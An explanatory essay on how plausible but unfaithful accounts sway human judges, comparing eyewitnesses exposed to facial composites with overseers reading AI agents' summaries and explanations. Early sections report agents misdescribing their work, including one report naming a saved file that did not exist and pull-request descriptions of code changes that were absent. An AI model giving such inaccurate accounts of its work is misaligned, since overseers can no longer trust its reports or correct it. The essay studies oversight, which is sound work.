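# Plausible AI reconstructions and the judgment of human overseers

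## What counts as a reconstruction, and how its effect on a judge is measured

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law require it. EU law requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14* page of its guide to the AI Act). An overseer is a person who decides whether an AI system's output or behaviour is correct or safe.

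Overseers increasingly work from AI-generated accounts. Some summarise the actions of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). Others explain why a model gave a particular answer, and a newer kind describes a model's internal state in words. Any of these accounts can read well and still be partly wrong, which raises the question of whether its errors shift the overseer's judgment towards them. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people who witness crimes since the 1980s.

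### Two cases

Suppose two people see a theft. Witness A works with a police artist or a computer program to build a composite, a likeness of the suspect's face made from memory. The police publish it. Witness B, who made no composite, sees A's in the news and looks at a lineup some days later. *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?* (Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues, 2020) reviews ten experiments on how seeing a composite affects a witness's later choice from a lineup. A good likeness might help B. But if a bad one happens to resemble an innocent man, the police might put him in the lineup because of that resemblance, and B might pick him out. Sporer and colleagues call this error a mix-up. One explanation is that B finds the man's face familiar but cannot tell whether the familiarity comes from the theft or from the news.

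A developer may give an AI agent a long job and, hours later, read the agent's summary before approving the result. Checking everything is rarely practical. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe how the evidence for any one choice is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. An agent analysing data may drop incomplete records, which changes the population the results describe. An agent scoring another model may replace exact matching with a looser test of similar meaning, which changes what the score means. Either choice may be reasonable, but a developer who reads only a summary that omits it cannot object to it.

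Sometimes the summary is just false. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on catching agents' inaccurate reports, reproduces the final report of an agent that could not access the document it was supposed to summarise. In the report, the agent named a file in which the summary had supposedly been saved and the tool that had saved it. No such file existed, and only a bracketed remark at the end marked the account as hypothetical.

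*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents misdescribe their changes in ordinary work. It covered 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, each with a written description) from five agents. By its automatic score, 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. That figure is rough, because the score caught only about 55% of the mismatches in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand. Among 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions, the most common fault was describing changes that the code did not contain (45.4%).

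Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the rest, but this gap may overstate how often they noticed the bad descriptions. More than half of the mismatched requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and reviewers rejected nearly all of those. Without Copilot, the same counts give an acceptance rate of about 62% for mismatched requests. Gong and colleagues also advise reviewers to check first that the code change is not empty, so some of the rejections were probably easy.

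The composite and the agent's summary are both reconstructions. A reconstruction is an account or image that stands in for something the judge cannot inspect directly, such as a face, a chain of actions or a model's internal state. The same events can have more than one reconstruction. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw an agent's run as a workflow recalled more of its major steps than people who saw it as a chat.

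The two cases are only partly alike. Witness B saw the thief and has a memory that the composite might alter. The developer usually saw none of the agent's work, so has no such memory and may only ever know the work through the summary. B also cannot look at the thief again, whereas the agent's log normally still exists and a developer with enough time can open it. Findings about witnesses therefore suggest what to look for in overseers, but they do not establish how large the effect will be.

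### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Later work on language models has kept these terms. Confabulation is specific, fluent detail that the source does not support, and it can raise plausibility while lowering faithfulness.

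Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains a small, clear example. Researchers at the company traced what happens inside its language model Claude when it adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and another working out the last digit precisely. When someone asks Claude how it reached 95, it describes the method that schools teach, with a carried 1. The answer is right and the explanation would satisfy any teacher, but it does not match the calculation that the researchers found. (Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they may not have seen all of it.)

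Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer and faithfully report the bad reasoning behind it. An overseer can use that explanation to find the flaw. A wrong answer with a convincing but unfaithful explanation is worse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who uses a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation shows how the model reached it.

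Plausibility also depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may accept a jargon-filled medical explanation that a doctor would reject. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct or the account is faithful.

This makes faithfulness hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users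 would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight misreported what the model had done. Evidence that explanations help an overseer is therefore not evidence that they are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses something by simplifying. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies that view to the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of models that work with activations, the lists of numbers that each represent a model's internal state at one point in its processing. The first model turns an activation into text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text.

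### Anchoring, automation bias and over-reliance

Three terms for a judge's errors overlap enough that writers often swap them.

Anchoring is the influence of a value or answer seen earlier on a later judgment. The classic account is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated an unrelated quantity, the percentage of countries in the United Nations that are African. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports a median estimate of 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among people who saw it stop at 10.

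Automation bias is accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report for NASA, divides the mistakes it causes into omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where people follow the machine's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In the experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, and half the students had a computer aid that prompted them. The aid failed to prompt them at six events and gave wrong instructions at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenter had told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were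 always accurate. They still did better than the unaided group over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices.

Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong. The term describes the result, whereas automation bias describes how the person reached it. A developer who approves an agent's work without opening the log shows automation bias even if the summary is right. One who reads the whole log, misunderstands it and approves faulty work has over-relied without automation bias. If a developer checks everything but their estimate of the remaining bugs still moves towards the number in the summary, they are anchored. The AI Act's text, as the European Commission publishes it, distinguishes over-reliance from automation bias less sharply, describing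 automation bias as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

### Measuring a pull on an estimate

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure the pull directly. The judge makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

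Say a reviewer first puts the chance that a piece of code is faulty at 40%, an AI system puts it at 70%, and the reviewer settles on 55%. The weight given to the AI's advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15/30, or 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain that a weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely. A negative weight means the judge moved away from the advice, perhaps out of distrust.

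The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers also often clip weights below 0 or above 1 to fit the scale, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect.

A larger problem is that the weight does not show whether moving was a mistake. If the advice is sound and independent of the judge's own estimate, moving about halfway toward it is generally sensible. The reviewer who moved from 40% to 55% became more accurate if the code was faulty and less accurate if it was fine, but the weight is 0.5 either way. To measure harm, an experimenter has to know the truth and look separately at the cases where the advice was wrong.

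### Lineups and the odds ratio

Witnesses and code reviewers mostly make choices, though, which have to be measured differently. In an experiment on witnesses, the experimenter knows who the culprit is and can build two kinds of lineup. The correct response is to pick the culprit from a target-present lineup, which includes that person, and to pick nobody from a target-absent lineup, which does not.

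Researchers often use an odds ratio to compare groups of witnesses. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other, and 1 means no difference. In one experiment from the review by Sporer and colleagues, 84% of witnesses who had seen no composite picked the right person, compared with 44% of those who had seen one. The odds of a correct pick were 84/16 = 5.25 without a composite and 44/56 = 0.79 with one, so the odds ratio is 0.79/5.25, or about 0.15, even though 44% is roughly half of 84%. When an event is common, an odds ratio makes the difference look much larger than the percentages do, so it helps to have both.

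That experiment used only target-present lineups, so its result has two possible explanations. The share of witnesses who picked a wrong person stayed at 6%, while the share who picked nobody rose from 10% to 50%. Seeing the composite may have damaged their memory, or it may have made them doubt themselves and hold back. Target-absent lineups help to distinguish these explanations, because witnesses who had only become more cautious would also pick fewer innocent people, while memory loss alone gives no reason to expect that. Only three of the ten experiments in the review included target-absent lineups.

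### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures the two readings separately. Sensitivity is how well a judge separates correct from incorrect cases. The criterion is how readily the judge says "yes" or "correct", regardless of sensitivity. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

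For a reviewer who accepts or rejects AI outputs, call it a hit when the reviewer accepts a correct output and a false alarm when the reviewer accepts a faulty one. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad. The criterion, c, is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to accept outputs and negative for one who accepts them easily.

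Consider a hypothetical reviewer who works first without explanations and then with them.

| Condition | Accepts correct outputs | Accepts faulty outputs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| With explanations | 75% | 65% | 0.29 | −0.53 |

Unaided, the reviewer's d′ is 0.253 − 0 = 0.253. With explanations, it is 0.674 − 0.385 = 0.289. The explanations have barely improved the reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell correct outputs from faulty ones. Almost all of the change is in the criterion, which has shifted by 0.40 towards accepting. With the old d′, a reviewer who accepts 65% of faulty outputs would accept about 74% of correct ones, close to the 75% in the table.

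Accuracy alone can completely hide an increase in the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer accepts. If half of the outputs are faulty, the reviewer decides correctly 55% of the time with or without explanations. If one in ten is faulty, explanations raise accuracy from 59% to 71%, and a study that reported only accuracy would make them look like a success. Yet in both cases, the reviewer accepts 65 of every 100 faulty outputs with explanations, compared with 50 without them. Whether that increase is justified depends on how much harm a faulty output does.

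*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a real gain in sensitivity from training. Analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, meaning they became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, while their criterion moved by only 0.12, a shift small enough to be chance.

These formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for correct and faulty cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a corrected measure for when it is not, but that measure requires an estimate of the two spreads, which can't be calculated from a single pair of acceptance rates. Experimenters can estimate the spreads by asking judges how confident they are, but many studies record only yes-or-no answers, and a small difference in d′ from such a study means little.

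### Three views of the evidence

Some researchers read the evidence as showing that a plausible but wrong reconstruction contaminates judgment, drawing judges towards its errors even when they have good information of their own. Others think the harm is rare and conditional. Sporer and colleagues, for instance, conclude that a misleading composite can impair identification, but only when the witness saw the culprit briefly, saw the composite shortly before the test and faced a lineup whose members did not look much alike. A third view is that AI assistance helps on balance, because overseers catch more errors with it than it causes.

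Skitka's flight simulation shows that one experiment can provide all three measures. Aided students followed wrong instructions that their own instruments contradicted. Such instructions came at only six events in a hundred, and the aided students outscored the unaided students overall.

The views part on these points:

- whether a wrong reconstruction lowers the judge's sensitivity or only shifts the criterion, which instructions or incentives might shift back;
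- how far people move towards an AI's answer when it is wrong, and how much those cases should count against the average;
- whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or mainly make them accept more of both;
- whether a reader can trust a text account of a model's internal state without some independent check on it;
- whether overseers are safer if they commit to a judgment before they see the AI's account, or whether it works better to change what they see.

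## The case that a plausible likeness contaminates judgment

The strongest form of the contamination view is about judges who already have good evidence of their own. Witness B saw the thief. If B then studies a vivid but wrong picture of the thief's face, on this view B will remember two faces, or a mixture of them, and will have no reliable way to tell which came from the theft. Telling B to be careful would do little good, because B would have to consult the damaged memory to do so. Automation bias is a milder problem, because the students in Skitka's simulator could have looked at their other instruments, which were still accurate.

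### Source-monitoring failure

Psychologists usually explain the effect as a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people work out where a memory came from. Sporer and colleagues describe how it could mislead a witness, roughly as follows:

1. B sees the thief, perhaps for a few seconds, and forms a memory of the face.
2. Days later, B sees the composite in the news and forms a second memory. B may see it many times.
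3. At the lineup, B looks at an innocent man who resembles the composite, and his face seems familiar.
4. B tries to work out why. People are poor at keeping track of what made something familiar, and the composite has the advantage of being more recent.
5. B takes the familiarity as a sign that this is the thief, and picks him.

On this account, B's memory of the thief may still exist, and the right prompt might bring it back. Some researchers have proposed instead that the composite updates or overwrites the original memory, so that it can't be recovered. A lineup choice seldom shows which happened.

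Something similar could happen to a developer who watches part of an agent's run and later reads the agent's summary. The next day, the developer might clearly remember that the agent removed duplicate records, but not know whether the memory came from the log or the summary. This prediction is an analogy from experiments on faces, which can make it more or less believable but can't confirm it.

### Misleading composites and mix-ups

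The largest effect comes from an experiment that Jenkins and Davies published in 1985. As Sporer and colleagues describe it, 210 people watched a film of a shoplifting incident. Experienced operators had made composites with Photofit, a kit of printed photographs of facial features. Some participants saw an accurate composite, some saw none, and others saw one with the wrong hair or a moustache that the thief did not have. Everyone then tried to pick the thief from a 12-person lineup that included three innocent people with the misleading features.

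Among people who had seen an accurate composite or no composite, 39.7% picked the thief, and nobody picked any of the three lookalikes. Among people who had seen a misleading composite, 12% picked the thief and 41% picked a lookalike. Correct picks were therefore about 28 percentage points lower in the second group, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the lookalike picks. Other responses (picking some other innocent person, or picking nobody) were about 13 points lower.

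No one in the comparison group, who had not seen a moustached composite, chose a moustached man, so a greater willingness to guess could hardly have produced the 41%. Greater caution would have lowered the figure. The composite drew people towards particular wrong faces, as the contamination view predicts.

It's less clear that the composite changed anyone's memory. A participant who remembered the thief badly might have reasoned that another witness had noticed a moustache, so there probably was one. Sporer and colleagues also suggest that a witness whose own memory has faded may cling to the composite. Relying on it would then be a sensible use of bad evidence, and would lead to the same choice as an altered memory. The errors in the composite were also large, since hair and facial hair matter a great deal in recognising a face.

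Jenkins and Davies ran two follow-ups with lineups, and Gibling (Jenkins under a later name) and Davies ran another in 1988. Franzen and Sporer ran two experiments in Germany in 1994. The table gives the results that Sporer and colleagues collected from all six. They measured the figures for the two follow-ups from printed graphs, so those are approximate.

| Experiment | Correct picks: accurate or no composite | Correct picks: misleading composite | Mix-ups: accurate or no composite | Mix-ups: misleading composite |
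|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Davies | 39.7% | 12.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| First follow-up | 57.5% | 39.5% | not available | 25.5% |
| Second follow-up | 32.5% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
| Gibling and Davies | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 22.9% |
| Franzen and Sporer, first | 38.9% | 56.0% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Franzen and Sporer, second | 49.2% | 50.0% | 5.1% | 13.3% |

On average, mix-ups rose from 2.7% to 24.1%. They rose in all five experiments that have figures for both groups, though by widely varying amounts. Mix-ups after a misleading composite averaged about 30% in the four British experiments and about 13% in the two German ones, where correct picks did not fall. Across all the target-present comparisons in the review, including those that did not count mix-ups, correct picks fell from 51.6% to 37.5%. These averages give small and large experiments equal weight.

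All of these lineups contained the thief. An innocent suspect is in most danger when the thief is absent, but there is less evidence for that case. Mix-ups in target-absent tests rose from an average of 11.0% to 21.7%. That average covers only three comparisons, and mix-ups fell in one of them.

Placing a lookalike in the lineup matches what police do when they make a man a suspect because he resembles a composite. If a second witness who has seen the composite then picks him, his resemblance to it and the identification seem to be independent evidence, but both may come from the same mistake in the composite.

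In *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021) recount the case of Kirk Bloodsworth, whom police arrested largely because he resembled a composite of a suspected child murderer. He received two life terms and spent nine years in prison before his exoneration. According to Innocence Project figures they cite, eyewitness misidentification played a part in 69% of 367 exonerations, and 27% of those misidentification cases involved a composite sketch. They note that these counts can't show that the sketches caused the mistakes.

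### Building a composite and viewing one

The best-known experiment in the field is the first of two in Wells, Charman and Olson (2005), *Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance*. It had 150 participants and used 50 different faces, so its result does not depend on one unusual face. Participants looked at a photograph for three minutes while rating the person on traits such as intelligence and warmth, then wrote a description. One group then went home. A second group built composites with a computer program called FACES, and each member of a third group looked at one of those composites. Two days later, everyone saw a six-photograph lineup that included the original person, and was warned that the person might not be there.

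The odds-ratio example of 84% correct without a composite and 44% with one comes from this experiment's controls and viewers. Builders managed only 10%. Their odds of a correct pick were 10/90 = 0.111, against 5.25 for controls, so the odds ratio is

5.25 / 0.111 ≈ 47

This is the source of the "47:1" that writers on the subject quote. Controls were right 8.4 times as often as builders, which is still a very large gap for such a small change in procedure.

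The full set of responses suggests that viewers and builders were affected differently. The last column gives the share of correct picks among people who picked anyone.

| Group | Right person | Wrong person | Nobody | Correct, among those who picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 84% | 6% | 10% | 93% |
| Viewers | 44% | 6% | 50% | 88% |
| Builders | 10% | 32% | 58% | 24% |

Viewers who picked someone were nearly as accurate as controls. The main difference was that half of the viewers refused to pick. The experimenters then asked everyone who had picked nobody to choose a face anyway. Kempen reports in *'It's the Thought that Counts'* that accuracy under this forced choice was 82% for viewers and 30% for builders. Controls would have scored between 84% and 94%, so viewers came close to matching them. Most viewers apparently still knew the face but had lost the confidence to say so,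 which is a change in criterion, while the builders seem to have lost much of the memory itself.

For viewers, then, the drop from 84% to 44% is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. But the experiment was also unlikely to detect a mix-up, because no one in the lineup had been chosen to resemble the composite. The composites were also poor likenesses. In a pilot study, people matched them to the right face only 25% of the time on average, and participants did better in the lineup when the composite was better.

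There was also no target-absent lineup to show whether the viewers' caution would also have protected innocent people. Wells and colleagues used target-absent lineups in their second experiment, but it had no viewer group. Its 200 participants saw the face in a video of a simulated crime. Building a composite again reduced correct identifications but did not increase mistaken ones when the target was absent.

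Official guidance soon reflected the finding about people who build composites. Tredoux and colleagues quote a 2009 draft policy from Wisconsin's attorney general warning that making a composite can damage a witness's ability to identify the culprit later. Two years later, in *State v. Henderson*, a court declined to make any finding without more research. The court's caution looks wise, since a close replication of the experiment did not reproduce the effect and the meta-analysis by Tredoux and colleagues found no significant harm from building a composite.

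### Confidence that no longer tracks accuracy

Wells and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy. Among controls it was .59, so confident witnesses were considerably more likely to be right. Among viewers it was .12, so confidence was a very weak predictor of accuracy.

On the contamination view, losing the link between confidence and accuracy may matter more than the drop in correct picks. Police and jurors can't see into a witness's memory, so they often use the witness's confidence to judge how accurate it is. An overseer who double-checks the AI outputs they feel least sure about relies on the same link. If a misleading account breaks it, the overseer becomes less accurate and can no longer rely on their own doubt to tell them which outputs to check.

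Part of the fall may reflect an exceptional control group, because a correlation of .59 is unusually high for this kind of research. That correlation also combines people who picked someone with people who picked nobody, and Sporer and colleagues note that confidence is normally a much better guide to accuracy for the first group. Franzen and Sporer reported separate correlations for people who picked someone. In their first experiment, the correlation was .42 without a composite, .19 after a good one and .12 after a bad one. In their second, the corresponding correlations were .00, .40 and .17. The correlation was low after a bad composite in both experiments, but in the second it was even lower without a composite.

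### Further tests of viewing

In an unpublished 2009 thesis, Kempen repeated the basic design of Wells and colleagues with 124 students in Cape Town. Participants saw the face for five seconds instead of three minutes, and the lineup showed the faces from a different angle. Controls picked the right person 65% of the time, compared with 44% for participants who built a composite and 37% for those who viewed one. Two of the lineups were unfair, because people who had never seen the target could pick the target out from a description. After Kempen removed those lineups, builders no longer differed significantly from controls, but viewers still did. Kempen concluded that exposure to a composite harms identification, whoever made it.

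Caution could again explain much of this. About 53% of viewers picked nobody, compared with 23% of controls, and the two groups picked wrong people at almost the same rate. When Kempen counted forced choices, 61% of viewers and 74% of controls were right, but with groups of about 40, that gap could easily be due to chance. Everyone then saw a second lineup, without the target. Five of the 38 viewers picked someone from it, compared with two of the 43 controls. If viewers were more cautious, they should have picked someone less often than controls, but these numbers are too small to settle the question.

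In a later experiment, everyone had to choose a face, so caution could not affect the results. *Facial composites and the misinformation effect (2016)* used a lineup of the target's face, the composite and four blends of the two. People who had built a composite picked a blend more often than people who had not, and those who had only viewed one showed similar contamination. This fits the idea that two memories can merge. However, a lineup of blends is very unlike a police lineup, and it gives people with a vague memory many nearly right faces to choose from.

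Photographs of a real lookalike have produced an even larger drop than most composites have. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) studied witnesses who search social media for the culprit before the police hold a lineup. Their 285 participants watched a 30-second film of a man stealing a handbag. Some then browsed an invented social network that included the thief's profile, others browsed a version with a lookalike's profile instead, and the rest did an unrelated task. A week later, each participant saw a lineup containing either the thief or the lookalike.

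When the thief was in the lineup, 45% of the people who had done the unrelated task identified him, compared with 11% of those who had seen the lookalike. Seeing the real thief's profile did not help, as 45% of that group also identified him. A good likeness therefore gave no benefit to offset the harm from a bad one. Sporer and colleagues found much the same for accurate composites.

When the thief was absent, Elphick and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, which may look like good news for witnesses. But compare how often people picked nobody:

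| Group | Thief in the lineup | Thief absent, lookalike present |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 34% | 61% |
| Saw the lookalike online | 56% | about 55% |

People in the first row correctly rejected the lineup much more often when the thief was missing, while people in the second row rejected it at the same rate whether he was there or not. Greater caution alone would have raised both rates. This pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity, but people may have become more cautious while some picked the lookalike because he was familiar. The photographs did harm under either explanation. The study used one thief and one lookalike, so another pair of faces might give a different result.

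### AI-edited photographs and videos

The experiments so far used composites or genuine photographs. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested AI-altered images. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, who had earlier shown that suggestion could lead people to falsely remember being lost in a shopping mall as children.

The experiment had 200 participants in four groups. They first had two minutes to look through 24 photographs, or about five seconds for each, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next they saw a second set of pictures, which differed by group:

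- the same photographs, unedited;
- the photographs with AI edits to 12 of the 24, such as a changed facial expression or an added military vehicle;
- five-second AI-generated videos made from the unedited photographs;
- five-second AI-generated videos made from the edited set.

Finally, they answered a question about a detail of each original photograph, with that part of the picture masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

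| Second set of pictures | False memories | Correct memories |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% |

People who had seen videos of the edited photographs gave about twice as many false answers as people who had seen the originals again (4.6 out of 12, compared with 2.3). The groups did not differ on the 12 unedited photographs, which suggests that the edits caused the difference, rather than one group having worse memories.

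The share of "unsure" answers stayed about the same in every group, so people were replacing correct answers with wrong ones rather than becoming more cautious. Average confidence in false memories was higher after the videos of edited photographs (5.4 out of 7) than after the originals (4.5), while confidence in correct memories did not change significantly. Confidence had become a worse guide to accuracy, as it had for the viewers in the experiment by Wells and colleagues.

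Participants formed false memories even though the instructions said that they would see "filtered" versions of the first pictures, and a label marked the second set as enhanced. Because every group saw a label, the experiment can't show whether labels reduced the effect. People who were more sceptical of the media, or more familiar with AI filters, were not significantly less prone to false memories.

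The experiment shows that edited images can mislead people within minutes when the original memory is weak. Participants saw each of the 24 photographs for only five seconds, which leaves a much poorer memory than watching a theft and is a far less complete look at the evidence than an overseer gets from reading a log carefully. A wrong answer might also be a guess based on the most recent picture. Source confusion is a likely explanation, but the experimenters did not test it, since they did not ask participants where each memory came from.

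Work on courts has not gone much further. The review *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings (2026)* calls for research into whether generated evidence can distort memory and lead people to make false confessions, a question it says nobody has studied directly. The experiment on edited photographs tested only memory distortion, and not in a legal setting.

### Photorealistic suspects in Goodyear

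Police have already begun to publish AI-generated likenesses. In April 2025, the police department in Goodyear, Arizona, released a lifelike picture of a man who had tried to grab a young woman in the street. ABC15's *Goodyear police release AI image of suspect accused of grabbing student* reports that the picture showed no real person and was based on statements from the victim and witnesses. The department released a second image that year, after a shooting in November.

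Officer Mike Bonasera, the department's sketch artist, made both. He told KJZZ, a local radio station, that he got the idea from an AI update and decided to try it on one of his own drawings (*Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI*, 2025). The police say he still interviews the witness and draws a sketch by hand, then uses ChatGPT to turn it into something like a photograph. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025) adds that the witness is present for this step, suggests corrections that Bonasera makes to the image, and approves the result.

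Bonasera thinks most people now ignore pencil drawings, and he says the first image brought in a large number of tips. The police use the images to get leads, not as grounds for an arrest. By December 2025, neither case had led to an arrest.

He had also tried the method on old sketches from cases where police had identified the suspect. Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated 'Mugshots' to Sketch Crime Suspects* reports that he thought the generated portraits closely resembled the real people. A firmer test would be to have strangers match the portraits to photographs. Kempen did this with the composites in the Cape Town experiment, and 33 people matched them to the right lineup about 20% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

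A pencil sketch can leave details vague, but a photorealistic image has to show skin, lighting and the exact shape of every feature. The program has to make up whatever the witness never described or can't remember. In Phoenix New Times' *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches*, Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, says one advantage of a sketch is that it looks rough, and a rough likeness may be all that someone's memory of a stranger can support. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) expects people to doubt a lifelike picture less than a drawing. He worries more about images with several small errors that add up than about completely wrong ones, which people will notice.

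The department had also posted AI-generated action figures of its officers the day before it published its first suspect image. Phoenix New Times found that the figure of Bonasera looked strikingly like the suspect in that image. One coincidence proves little, but it shows that a generated face can happen to resemble someone who had nothing to do with the crime.

In September 2026, a sheriff ended the related practice of using AI to enhance photographs of suspects, as Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*. His office had taken down an altered image that it had posted after a break-in at a speedway. Investigators there could still compare the altered image with the original photograph, but in Goodyear the only original is the witness's memory, and the witness watches the lifelike version take shape.

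Whether realism makes contamination worse is still untested. The closest evidence comes from the edited photographs. Turning them into videos made people more confident in their false memories and gave them fewer correct ones. It also raised the false-memory rate from 31.4% to 38.7%, but that increase was not statistically significant, and movement is not the same as realism. A realistic picture might even help some witnesses by making it easier to notice that the nose or the jaw is wrong. Sporer and colleagues suggest that people may disregard a composite that plainly conflicts with what they remember. In their 2020 review, they found no exposure experiment that used the newer composite programs, let alone generated photographs. A direct test would show witnesses the same wrong face as either a pencil sketch or a lifelike image, then show them a lineup, with or without the culprit, that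 includes an innocent person who resembles that face.

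## The case that the harm is rare and depends on conditions

In the first experiment by Wells and colleagues, building a composite cut correct identifications from 84% to 10%. That result doesn't seem typical. If it were, police would have to choose between asking a witness for a likeness and asking the same witness to view a lineup. In most other experiments, people who built a composite did about as well as people who didn't, and some experiments on viewing composites have also found little harm. Researchers who think the harm is rare start from these results. They can accept that a misleading composite sometimes leads a witness to identify an innocent man, but they think this takes a particular combination of circumstances.

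### Twenty-three studies of building

Tredoux and colleagues combined 23 studies of people who built a composite themselves, with 2,276 participants in total. Ten of the studies were unpublished, which helps offset journals' tendency to favor experiments that find an effect. Many studies measured more than one kind of response, so the analysis included 56 effects.

An odds ratio below 1 here means that builders gave the response less often than people who built nothing. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what values fit the data.

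| Response | All studies | Without the Wells results |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right person | 0.67 (0.41 to 1.11) | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
| Picked a wrong person, target present | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.49) | 0.71 (0.51 to 1.00) |
| Picked anyone, target absent | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.28) | not given |

Across the studies, about 66% of people who built nothing picked the right person. Starting from that rate, an odds ratio of 0.67 would put builders at about 57%, and the data would fit anything from 44% to 68%. Without the Wells results, the estimate for builders is 66%, with a range from 59% to 73%. Neither estimate shows a significant effect, but the first is less reassuring because its range includes a fall from 66% to 44%, which would matter a great deal to a prosecutor.

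The target-absent result is steadier. It comes from 12 comparisons, none of which found a significant difference.

Tredoux and colleagues were surprised, because research on misinformation had led them to expect harm. They suggest that composites are too crude to cause much confusion. Most of the studies used programs designed before 2005, whose output does not look like a real face, and people tend to resist misinformation when they notice that it conflicts with what they saw.

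The studies also had witnesses build composites sooner than they would in police work. In half of the studies, people started within about eight minutes of seeing the face, whereas a real witness usually waits at least a day or two. *The impact of forensic delay* (2025) found that people's ability to name the person in a composite dropped sharply when the witness had waited three to four hours to build it, and fell to almost nothing after a week. Real composites may therefore be worse than the ones in the meta-analysis. Few of the studies measured how good their composites were, so they don't show whether bad ones do more damage.

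### Whether to leave out the Wells results

Eight statistical tests by Tredoux and colleagues suggested that both results from Wells and colleagues were outliers. No other article in the collection reported a significant fall in correct picks. With the two results included, about 74% of the variation between studies was beyond what chance would produce. Without them, the figure was 34%, and chance could plausibly explain the remaining variation.

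That improvement is weak evidence by itself, because removing the most extreme results from any set makes the rest look more alike. A flaw in the experiments that produced those results, or a failure to replicate them, would be a better reason to exclude them.

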